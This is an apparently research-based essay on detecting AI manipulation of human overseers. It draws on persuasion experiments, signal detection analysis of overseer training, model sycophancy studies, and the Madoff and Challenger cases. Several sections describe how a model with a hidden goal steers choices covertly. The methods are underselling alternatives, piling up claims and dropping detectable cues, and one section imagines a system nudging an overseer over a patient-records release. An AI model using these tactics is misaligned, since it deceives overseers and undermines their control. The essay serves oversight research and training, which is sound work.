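The hidden goal had a large effect, and the list of tactics added nothing measurable. But with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate additional effect from the tactics. The table's purchase figures for the first two agents come from the paper's detailed results and match the statistical tests; the abstract gives different figures, 35.8% and 62.3%.

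Besides its goal, the second agent received the user's personality scores and instructions to consider the user's vulnerabilities before replying, as the third agent did. It may have produced some of the listed tactics on its own. Sabour and colleagues report how often the third agent used each tactic, but not how often the second did.

The third agent rarely used the tactics people usually associate with manipulation. Its most common tactic was describing how pleasant the harmful option would be, which appeared in 29.8% of replies about purchases and 45.8% of replies about emotional problems. Urgency appeared in 3.0% and 0.3% of replies, respectively, and guilt in 2.4% and 5.1%. A reviewer looking only for pressure would have found little in most of these conversations.

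The tactics may also have made people suspicious of the agent. In the purchase decisions, 11 of the 38 people who talked to the third agent mentioned signs of hidden influence, compared with 5 of the 38 who talked to the second. The difference was not statistically significant, and the survey had no direct question about hidden motives, so more people may have been suspicious than said so. Still, a persuader has good reason to avoid tactics that don't help it and could reveal its motives.

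### Manipulation scores and changes of mind

In the PUPPET study, Shen and colleagues tested more directly whether manipulation scores predict belief change. Participants asked GPT-4o everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points. A harmful hidden goal roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move toward the harmful belief.

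The researchers then scored every conversation with prompts from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation and persuasion. Of the nine resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly correlated with the size of the belief change, and that correlation was weak (0.137). The other eight correlations were close to zero, ranging from −0.049 to 0.039.

Part of the reason may be that the researchers compared the scores with how far each person moved, in either direction, so someone who recoiled from a manipulative argument counted the same as someone who gave in to it. GPT-4o also did all the scoring, on conversations it had helped produce, and its mistakes would weaken any real relationship. The results are strong evidence against using these scores to estimate how far someone has been influenced, but weaker evidence that manipulation has no effect.

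Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the new belief rating directly. For four models, predicted and actual change correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. But the most accurate model was still off by an average of 14.3 points, only slightly better than the 15.7-point error from predicting that nobody would change. An overseer who wants to know whether a conversation has influenced them would do better to write down their opinion before it starts.

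### Steering by underselling the alternatives

The shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues shows how a model can influence a choice without pressuring anyone. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalog, using either a search page or one of five AI models. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

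| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each person was scored on the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or given a zero if they noticed no bias, and the detection score is the average. Most people noticed no bias, and even when the model did nothing to hide its aim, only 22.3% reported any, though those who did could usually identify the sponsored books. The warning and labels improved detection but did not significantly reduce the model's influence.

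Praise did not predict which books people chose, but the persuading models praised nearly all the sponsored books, so there was little variation to learn from. The best predictor was how much more often a model attached caveats and warnings to the other books than to the sponsored ones, followed by how often it described the other books too flatly to interest anyone. Tailoring the recommendation to the reader came third. Salvi and colleagues did not assign these strategies at random, so some readers may have been both easier to persuade and more likely to receive them.

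An AI system could steer an overseer in the same way. If asked about the patient records, it might write a careful paragraph on cancelling the release, then give a one-day delay half a sentence and add that delays "can cause complications". None of DeepMind's eight cues clearly fits this message. The overseer might notice the imbalance by asking the system to describe each option at equal length, starting with the drawbacks of the one it favors.

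### Persuading with facts

A study of political persuasion provides further evidence that influence does not depend on visible pressure. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested several possible sources of a model's influence. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the main source was how rich in facts the replies were, while personalization and larger models mattered less.

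*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a later study by the UK AI Security Institute, supports this explanation. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its effect on people's opinions, originally roughly 14 percentage points, fell by 4.2 points. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

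The limit also made the AI slower and briefer, so the number of claims may not have been responsible. Forceful wording is an unlikely explanation because the AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than the total number of claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

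Honest experts also cite many facts, so an overseer can't treat a dense argument as a sign of manipulation. But density shouldn't reassure the overseer either, because a system could fill its message about the patient records with precise figures, and the overseer might feel well informed even if they were wrong. The overseer would learn more by checking three claims chosen at random than by reading all thirty-seven.

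Facts may be better at changing opinions than at producing actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects of AI conversations on political behavior. But the comparison with expert persuaders cites earlier evidence that information-dense conversations are less effective at moving people to political action, and that effects on attitudes and actions can be unrelated. In that comparison's own fundraising experiment, the AI told people what their donations would achieve and raised 14.7 pence more per person, out of a possible £1, than professional canvassers did. Approving or stopping a release is also an action, so changes of opinion alone may be a poor guide to how an overseer would behave.

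### Does laboratory persuasion happen in the world?

A common objection to this research is that the large effects found in experiments have not appeared at scale outside them. This may be partly because researchers paid people to read and answer an AI's messages, and the conversations in the comparison with expert persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a message or close the window. Audience size also varies far more than persuasiveness, so a very persuasive system that reaches few people may change little.

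The effects also fade. When the same researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still detectable, whereas the human persuaders' effect was not. In the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

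These are good reasons to doubt predictions of mass persuasion, but they are less reassuring for an overseer. The overseer's job includes reading the system's messages, so the system already has their attention. It also needs to influence only one person, and only until three o'clock. If the overseer changes their mind again in the spring, the patients' names may already be public.

An overseer may also be harder to persuade than the participants in these experiments, most of whom had little at stake and no professional duty to be skeptical. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical choices, and the funds and supplements in DeepMind's experiment were invented. But in Anthropic's experiment with professional analysts, AI agents changed many of the analysts' preferences, which suggests that expertise is only partial protection.

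### How little a clean conversation proves

DeepMind's figures give a rough idea of how much reassurance an overseer should take from finding no cues. The model with only a hidden goal used them in 8.8% of its policy replies, so 91.2% of its replies had none. If cues occurred independently, the share of five-reply conversations with no cues at all would be:

0.912⁵ ≈ 0.63

About 63% of conversations with a model that was covertly trying to change someone's opinion would therefore show no cues of manipulation. The true share is probably higher, because the cues are likely to cluster in some conversations.

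Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has a hidden goal, and then finds no cues in five replies. Even if honest systems never used cues, the chance would fall only to about 14%. Honest systems do sometimes use them, or at least the judge sometimes flags their replies, so the absence of cues is even weaker evidence that a system has no hidden goal.

The calculation also assumes that the system isn't trying to avoid the cues. A system that knew the list could avoid them deliberately. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, current models instructed to hide their persuasion used the most telling strategies less, and people's detection scores fell by almost half.

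### Which signs are expensive to give up

In the shopping experiment, persuasion was less effective when the models hid it. When the chat merely listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. Open persuasion raised this by 34.4 percentage points and hidden persuasion by 13.9, about 60% less. A sign is more useful to an overseer if a manipulator loses influence by avoiding it.

A careful manipulator could apparently drop praise, guilt, frightening language and phrases such as "act now" and lose little influence. In DeepMind's policy studies, using many more cues brought no detectable benefit, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Sabour and colleagues' agent did as well without a list of tactics as with one. Looking for these signs will therefore mostly catch systems that are careless or don't expect anyone to look.

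Models lose more influence when they give up one-sided comparisons. When the models in the shopping experiment hid their persuasion, they almost stopped giving the other books flat descriptions. They also tailored their recommendations less often and attached caveats to the other books less often. These changes accounted for about 57% of the influence they lost, though again the researchers did not assign the strategies at random. Sending fewer claims also seems to reduce influence, given the 4.2-point drop for the slower and briefer AI, but an honest system that sent fewer claims would lose about as much.

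A manipulator with a false case would probably find it hardest to stop obstructing outside checks, because a competent check could expose the whole case. The same is true of deadlines that leave no time for a check and secrecy that excludes everyone who could do one, however calmly the system words them.

None of these experiments tests this ranking, because they gave people little or no opportunity to check the models' claims. DeepMind's participants could not leave their browser window, which stopped them from looking up the invented charities. Salvi and colleagues asked people not to search the web for information about the books. The products in Sabour and colleagues' experiment had no names to search for. The models could succeed without discouraging checking because the researchers had already limited it. The finding that a model with a hidden goal influences people about as well without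 special tactics may therefore not hold for an overseer who can call a statistician.

A better test would give half the participants access to an independent expert and make some of the model's cases true and others false. Researchers could then measure how often the model discouraged people from consulting the expert in each kind of case, and how much influence it lost when instructed not to. This loss should be small when the case is true. It should also be small when the model misleads by leaving something out, unless the expert knows to look for what is missing.

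## Teaching overseers the warning signs

Training overseers to recognize urgency, isolation, flattery and discouraged checking would probably help them catch more manipulative messages. But they might also reject honest messages more often, and an organization that tested them only on manipulative messages after the training would not notice.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It grew out of studies of Second World War radar operators, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or static. Here, the theory assumes that each message gives an overseer some evidence of manipulation. Manipulative messages give more on average, but the two groups overlap, because an honest warning about a three o'clock deadline can look more manipulative than a smooth lie. The overseer flags a message if the evidence exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion.

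Discrimination is how far apart the two groups are for that overseer, and response bias is where the overseer puts the cutoff. The phishing experiments measured discrimination with d′. A second measure, c, locates the cutoff:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is now the share of manipulative messages the overseer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest ones. A c of 0 puts the cutoff halfway between the averages of the two groups. The overseer is reluctant to flag messages if c is positive and quick to flag them if it is negative. Both formulas assume that the evidence in the two groups follows normal curves with the same spread.

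Suppose a course on the warning signs has these results:

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative messages flagged | 60% | 80% |
| Honest messages flagged | 20% | 43% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −0.84 | −0.18 |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| c | 0.29 | −0.33 |

The course shifted the overseers' cutoff but hardly changed d′, which would not have changed at all if false alarms had risen to 40% instead of 43%. The overseers now flag more messages of both kinds, so the course would look successful to someone who counted only the manipulative ones. Telling the overseers to be more suspicious could have had the same effect without a course.

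If 10 of every 1,000 messages are manipulative, the overseers flag 6 of those 10 before the course, along with 198 honest messages. Afterward they flag 8 of the 10, along with 426 honest ones. That is 114 more false alarms for each extra manipulative message they catch. This may be worthwhile if a flag leads only to a short phone call, but not if overseers ignore whatever they flag.

The students in Tornblad and colleagues' phishing experiment called legitimate emails phishing almost as often as they did real phishing emails, so their discrimination was poor, with a d′ of only about 0.11. Urgent wording only made them more suspicious of legitimate emails, so a lesson that simply told them to distrust deadlines might have made their judgments worse.

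### Games that teach manipulation techniques

Psychologists have tested this kind of teaching most extensively with games about fake news. The games are based on inoculation theory, the idea that exposure to a weakened form of a manipulative technique helps people resist it later. In *Bad News*, the player builds a fake news empire using six techniques, including stirring up negative emotions, spreading conspiracy theories and discrediting opponents. In early studies, people rated the reliability of headlines before and after playing. They rated fake headlines as less reliable afterward, and the researchers concluded that the game had helped them spot misinformation.

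Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. Because people had rated the headlines on a seven-point scale, they could treat each point as a possible cutoff and measure discrimination between true and false headlines across all the cutoffs. Compared with control groups, most of which played Tetris, the players' discrimination improved by a Cohen's d of 0.08, which was not statistically significant. Their bias toward calling headlines false increased significantly, by 0.41.

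The original studies concentrated on fake headlines. In two of the reanalyzed experiments, people rated 18 fake headlines and three true ones, and the main analysis left out the true ones.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that comparing the changes for fake and true headlines can also mislead. Suppose someone flags 29% of fake headlines and 5% of true ones before a game, and 60% and 20% afterward. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, is 1.09 both times, even though flagging rose by 31 points for fake headlines and only 15 for true ones. A person who starts out flagging very few true headlines can produce this pattern just by becoming more suspicious.

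Researchers outside the games' design team have had similar results. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four repeats of an earlier *Bad News* experiment, each run by a team of psychology students and using more true items than the original, with 353 participants in all. Players' belief in false tweets fell (Cohen's d = 0.58), but their belief in true tweets fell almost as much (d = 0.51). Their ability to tell the two apart did not improve.

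Becoming more suspicious may be the wrong change for many people. The John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* summarizes research by the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and two colleagues, who found that people are quite good at telling true information from false. When bias misleads people, it more often makes them reject a truth than accept a falsehood.

### The designers' replies

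The games' designers have both defended and improved them. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) reject as hyperbole the critics' warning that such games could have devastating consequences, such as a loss of trust in vaccines. They argue that someone who rates a true headline 6.5 out of 7 before playing and 6 afterward still considers it very reliable. This is a fair point about newspaper readers, but it is less reassuring for an overseer who has to approve or reject a request, because even a small shift can lead them to reject a borderline warning.

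Leder and colleagues also added a short exercise to the end of *Bad News* and another game, *Harmony Square*. Players judged whether several headlines were misleading and learned at once whether they were right, and why. In the *Harmony Square* version, players who called a real headline misleading saw a warning not to be too skeptical and a reminder that "sometimes a headline is just a headline". The table shows how average reliability ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed between the start and end of each game.

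| | Fake headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmony Square* without feedback | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| *Harmony Square* with feedback | −0.19 | +0.77 |
| *Bad News* without feedback | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| *Bad News* with feedback | −0.26 | +0.20 |

Players who got no feedback lost trust in both true and fake headlines, while those who got feedback trusted true headlines more than before. The exercise did not make the second group any more suspicious of fake headlines, so nearly all of the benefit came from correcting excess suspicion. Players used the two versions at different times, and the researchers could not randomly assign who used which. But two laboratory experiments, with 191 and 321 people, also found that feedback generally improved accuracy on both kinds of headline a week later.

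The designers' other reply is based on more data. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious in general.

The psychologist Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this persuasive but not decisive, because all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognize, adding more of them does not remove it. Stafford also points to an independent 2024 study, which again found that people became more suspicious but no better at telling real from fake. Whether the games work is therefore still disputed. The case for feedback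 is stronger, because in the designers' own data, players became too skeptical without it.

### Trust after a run of good advice

Working with a reliable system can move an overseer's cutoff in the other direction. In *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024), people played a quiz with hints from Llama 2, a language model released in 2023. They knew that some hints might be misleading but still followed 459 of the 1,373 that were, or 33%. Players who had seen a larger share of truthful hints were worse at rejecting misleading ones.

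These players were also more willing to follow hints of any kind, so their experience seems to have changed their trust in the system more than their ability to judge a hint. Age and education made no significant difference, and neither did whether someone played at a mathematics event for school students or at a machine learning conference. An overseer whose system has been right for months may also become slow to question it, and technical expertise may not prevent this.

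### How AI overseers respond to pressure

An AI overseer faces the same choice between giving way and standing firm. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested whether seven language models could tell when to do each. For each model, they found questions it consistently answered correctly and others it consistently answered wrongly. A simulated user then told the model to change its answer. The user was wrong about the first set and right about the second, but used identical wording for both, apart from the answer and any source cited.

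In this experiment, a concession is a hit if the user is right and a false alarm if the user is wrong. The table compares messages that simply disagree with messages that cite a textbook.

| Model | Disagreement: user wrong | Disagreement: user right | d′ | Citation: user wrong | Citation: user right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.0% | 46.0% | 1.64 | 14.0% | 66.7% | 1.50 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.7% | 83.0% | 0.89 | 78.0% | 86.4% | 0.32 |
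| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3% | 79.1% | 0.68 | 97.3% | 92.7% | −0.45 |

Ranking these three models only by how often they accepted valid corrections would put GPT-6 Luna last, although it was the best at telling valid corrections from invalid ones. Llama 3.3 70B conceded in at least 96% of conversations whether the user was right or wrong.

The models could not look up the textbooks, and the messages did not describe their contents. Even so, citations made five of the seven models more likely to concede and four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better than chance. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, which should have made the task easier for any model that recognized the titles.

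More forceful wording had much less effect. Only one of the seven models conceded more often as the wording got stronger, and the two GPT-6 models conceded less often.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, reached a similar conclusion about fallacies and emotional appeals. They tested eight models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, on 200 questions. After the first answer, the user pushed a particular reply three times, either only repeating it or adding a fallacy (such as an appeal to popularity) or an expression of joy or despair. By the end, the models had adopted the user's position in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with a fallacy and 13.2% with an emotional appeal. An AI overseer that had learned to resist only emotional or fallacious language could still be swayed by simple repetition.

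The difficulty of checking the user's claim mattered far more. In logic puzzles, the models adopted a wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it, and in 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. Most of this happened because the models could not work out the right answer. On the harder puzzles, they gave in 35.5% of the time when they could not solve the puzzle themselves, but only 3.5% of the time when they could. Two of the models repeated the test with maximum reasoning, and neither adopted any wrong answers to the puzzles or sets of equations.

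Newer models also seem to resist pressure better. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models in scripted conversations in which a user insists on a falsehood, pleads for a document the model should not write, or wants praise for a bad plan. Models that scored higher on a general capability index gave in less often, with correlations of −0.64 and −0.69 in two sets of conversations. But neither Parikh nor Yang and colleagues, who used questions with a known answer, included users who were right to object, so these tests, like a course exam with no honest messages, cannot distinguish a model with good judgment from a stubborn one.

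### Telling a model what to distrust

Basta and colleagues also tried something close to a written lesson in the warning signs. They told three of the models to treat insistence, claimed expertise, emotional appeals and reports of what others think as reasons to recheck an answer, but not to change it. The models were to change an answer only if a specific argument or fact held up.

The lesson mostly made the models concede less often, whether the user was right or wrong. When the user claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna's concessions fell from 6.7% to 0.7% for wrong users and from 60.8% to 31.9% for right users. Llama's fell from 97% to 11% for wrong users and from 99% to 38% for right users. Only Llama showed a reliable improvement in telling right users from wrong ones, and part of that may be because it had started out conceding to almost everyone. The smallest of the three, Ministral 3 3B,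 hardly changed.

The models did much better when they had something to check. In a second experiment, each model worked as a support agent that could change a customer's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Users again claimed authority, cited sources or kept insisting. Five of the seven models never changed the address without a valid confirmation, in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of the requests that had one. Llama was among the five, although it had abandoned nearly every correct answer in the first experiment.

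The task was simple, the rule was clear, and the models received the result of the check automatically. An overseer judging a sixty-page proof gets no such result. Still, the experiment suggests that a rule tied to an outside fact can protect even a model that is easily swayed by argument.

### What a course should contain

A course for overseers should mix honest urgent messages with manipulative ones. If every urgent message in the practice material is manipulative, a trainee can get full marks by flagging urgency, and will keep doing that at work. For example, two exercises could both warn of a three o'clock release and ask the trainee to leave out the usual reviewer. When the trainee proposes a statistician instead, the system in the first exercise agrees, while the one in the second objects to everyone the trainee suggests. The course also needs calm, polite messages that mislead by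 leaving something out.

Some of the manipulative messages should argue for conclusions the trainee already favors. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) treat readiness to accept information that fits one's views as separate from both general suspicion and the ability to tell true information from false. An overseer with this bias might look for warning signs only in messages whose conclusions they dislike.

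Trainees need feedback on both kinds of error. After missing a manipulative message, they should learn which sign or check would have exposed it. After rejecting an honest one, they should learn what harm their mistake would have caused, such as exposing patients' names, and how they could have confirmed the warning in time. Without this second kind of feedback, training could produce general suspicion, as the games did when they lacked it.

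The course should spend much of its time on outside checks. Trainees could phone a colleague playing the publications office, find a contact that the system did not supply, or reduce a sixty-page claim to one record that a statistician can test in ten minutes. In the earlier example, the overseer who checks rejects 90% of false cases and 5% of true ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.9, compared with about 1.1 for the overseers who had only studied the signs. These figures are invented, but a good check is likely to help more than any realistic improvement in reading messages.

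Trainers should test overseers on new manipulative and honest messages, and report d′ and c along with the hit and false-alarm rates used to calculate them. One person's score is very imprecise. With 20 messages of each kind, a measured d′ of 1.09 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 1.9, so trainers should compare groups rather than individuals. One group should take the tests without the course, because repeating a test can change how people answer. In Graham and colleagues' experiments, even students who had only played Tetris were slightly more suspicious the second time.

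## When the emergency or the disclosure is genuine

An honest warning about a real emergency can contain most of the signs that a course teaches overseers to notice. The table gives an honest reason for each sign, with an example from the message about the patient records.

| Sign | Honest reason | In the release case |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | The harm has its own timetable | The agency publishes at three o'clock |
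| Leaving out the usual reviewer | The reviewer may have caused the problem | The reviewer may have planted the weakness |
| Secrecy | A suspect could destroy evidence or punish the source | The reviewer could alter the activity logs |
| Discrediting other sources | The sources are wrong or out of date | The last audit used an older file |
| Discouraging a check | A full check would take longer than the emergency allows | Nobody can read sixty pages in an hour |
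| Fear | The danger is as serious and likely as the speaker says | Anyone with a public register could name patients |
| Flattery | The speaker has a real reason to choose this listener | This overseer found a similar fault in March |
| Insistence | Nobody acted on earlier warnings | The system reported the fault twice last week |

Insistence is especially easy to misread, because someone who sees only the fifth warning may take it for badgering.

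### Markopolos and the SEC

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money, until he confessed in December 2008. The inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, then investigated why the agency had missed the fraud. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, counted six substantive complaints to the SEC between 1992 and 2008.

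The most detailed complaint came from Harry Markopolos, an investment analyst, who sent versions in 2000, 2001 and 2005. In the last one, he listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". He argued, for example, that Madoff's returns were impossibly steady and that Madoff could not be trading as many options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price) as he claimed.

The SEC's Boston office found the complaint impressive and sent it to New York, where Madoff worked. The New York staff were skeptical almost immediately. Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) quotes one investigator who had "qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst". Another wrote that Markopolos wanted to make money from exposing the fraud and was on a "fishing expedition".

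In the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Kotz testified that SEC staff discounted Markopolos because he was not an insider and had mentioned a bounty, a reward for informants. But Markopolos had described two possible frauds, a Ponzi scheme and front running, which means trading ahead of customers' orders. Of the two, only front running could have earned him a bounty, and he had called it unlikely. If he had mainly wanted the money, he would have ranked front running as more likely.

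Meaghan Cheung, a branch chief in the New York office, gave a fuller explanation through her lawyers. Morvillo Abramowitz's *Submission on Behalf of Meaghan Cheung*, written to persuade Kotz not to blame her, argues that she took the complaint seriously but had reasons to be careful with Markopolos. He pressed her for details of a confidential investigation and, within a month, threatened to go to the *Wall Street Journal*. He said he feared for his safety. He told her to keep lawyers out of interviews and was disappointed that she was one.

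An overseer checking for signs of manipulation could have marked pressure, fear and isolation here. The threat was a good reason not to tell Markopolos about the investigation, but it had no bearing on whether Madoff had bought any options.

Cheung had also dealt with a false alarm before, when a short-seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, sent her a baseless complaint in order to trade on the bad news. Her lawyers note that Markopolos, too, had emailed his associates about how to profit from a Madoff scandal, although that email became public only later. A tipster's financial interest is a reason to check a tip promptly rather than dismiss it. A false tip can make money if the market reacts before anyone checks it, but someone who is sure of a fraud may also expect to profit from its exposure.

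### What the staff could have checked

Kotz's experts said the most important step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme is to confirm the trading with an independent third party. The SEC came close to doing this several times.

| Inquiry | Outside source | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | The Depository Trust Company, which held independent records of share positions | Got its records from Madoff instead of from the company |
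| 2004–05, first examination | The NASD, a body that regulated brokers | Drafted a request for trading data but never sent it |
| 2004–05, second examination | A financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that his account showed no activity for the period, but did not follow up |
| 2005–06, Cheung's investigation | The NASD | Learned that Madoff had no options positions on a given date, but took no further step |
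| 2005–06, Cheung's investigation | European firms that supposedly traded with Madoff | Drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

The examiners in the first 2004–05 inquiry held back their request because they expected the data to take too long to review. In fact there would have been little to review, because Madoff was not making the trades. Kotz's office later compared customer statements with the Depository Trust Company's records and saw the mismatch immediately. Kotz agreed with the committee's chairman that a single phone call or letter could have exposed the fraud.

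Cheung's lawyers reply that her branch was short-staffed, that SEC examiners had assured her the trades took place in Europe, and that Madoff's largest client vouched for him. These points help explain how conscientious people missed the fraud. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that improper connections to Madoff had influenced the staff. But Madoff himself testified that he traded in Europe, and nobody obtained the European firms' records to check this.

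The staff had noticed that Madoff's accuser was difficult, but Madoff's own manner deserved more attention because he was discouraging checks. According to Kotz, he sat with junior examiners for hours, told them he was on the shortlist to chair the SEC, and became aggressive when they asked for information he did not want to give. He also steered them toward front running and away from the Ponzi scheme.

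### The night before the Challenger launch

The engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger wanted more people to hear their concerns, and they had no reward to collect. On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F for the next morning's launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and make them slower to seal, which could let hot gas escape.

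The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructs the teleconference that began at about 8:45 that evening. Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. That flight also had the worst leak past a primary seal.

The warning had weaknesses. It came the night before the launch, and some of the charts were handwritten. When NASA asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had leaked much more, which he had seen when he inspected the hardware. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that NASA officials later said they had rejected the advice because the data "didn't hold together".

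George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but he would not go against it. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again with a sketch and photographs, then stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

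Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its rockets were ready, but that evening it was trying to prove that they would fail. The engineers could not have proved that even with hindsight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the seals did not fail. The engineers had good evidence of a higher risk, which is less than proof of failure but should be enough to delay a launch.

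Participants disagreed about how much pressure NASA applied. Hardy recalled an ordinary technical discussion in which anyone could speak, and the senior Thiokol manager said the word "appalled" had made little difference to him. The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer, at the urging of NASA's Marshall center.

### What NASA could have checked that night

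NASA could have asked whether anyone had tested the joint at the forecast temperature, without settling how temperature affected the leaks. Mulloy later testified that the coldest test he knew of the seal and putty together was at 40°F. Two tests of the seal at 30°F had used a scaled test device, not a real joint. All of these tests were at temperatures warmer than the forecast for the morning.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, raised this question that night. He doubted that every part of the motor was qualified even down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant. McDonald called this reading "asinine" because so much propellant would barely cool in several hours of extreme cold. His language was rude, but his argument was easy to check. He told the commission that the data were inconclusive but that some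 were going in the wrong direction.

NASA's booster managers could also have told their superiors. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy discussed the weather facing the booster recovery ships with Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, but did not mention the seals. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation. That was easier to say after the accident, but managers had denied him the chance to decide with that information.

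Finally, NASA could have waited a few hours. In an earlier call that day, Thiokol had suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon, and NASA had already postponed it once that day because of high winds. Mulloy worried that a permanent 53°F limit might prevent any launch until April, which would have been a serious setback, but NASA didn't have to accept that limit to delay the launch by a few hours.

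Markopolos and the Thiokol engineers are famous because they were right. Their cases show that honest people can look unreliable, but we can't infer from them how often someone who looks unreliable is being honest. NASA must also have heard late objections that turned out to be groundless, and these rarely lead to a public inquiry.

### A confidential request that was a fraud

In June 2014, the controller of Scoular, a grain company in Nebraska, received emails from someone posing as its chief executive. According to an FBI affidavit, the sender claimed that the company was secretly buying a business in China, that the matter took priority over other work, and that securities rules required the controller to discuss it only through that email address. The sender also told him to get payment details from a named person at the accounting firm KPMG. He called the number given in the emails,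 and a man answered to that name. The controller sent $17.2 million in three transfers.

The request was plausible because companies do keep acquisitions secret, Scoular had been considering expansion in China, and KPMG was its auditor. The controller called to check, but used a phone number the fraudsters had supplied. Their demand for secrecy also ruled out speaking to the chief executive in person, although he supposedly already knew about the acquisition. Calling his usual number would have exposed the fraud without revealing anything to an outsider.

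### How often reports turn out to be true

Workplace hotline reports are a broader sample than famous cases. NAVEX, which runs hotlines for thousands of employers, has found in recent years that a typical employer substantiates somewhat more than four in ten of the reports it investigates. Employers substantiate anonymous reports less often than named ones, but they still substantiate many, so an overseer who dismissed every anonymous report would reject many true ones.

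A report is substantiated if the investigator finds enough evidence to support it, which depends on the quality of the investigation as well as on whether the report is true. Suppose 60 of 100 named reports are true, and investigators confirm 70% of the true ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. They will substantiate 42 + 2 = 44 reports. Now suppose 60 of 100 anonymous reports are also true, but investigators confirm only 50% of the true ones because they cannot question the source. If they still wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, they will substantiate 30 + 2 = 32. The anonymous reports have a lower substantiation rate even though they are just as often true.

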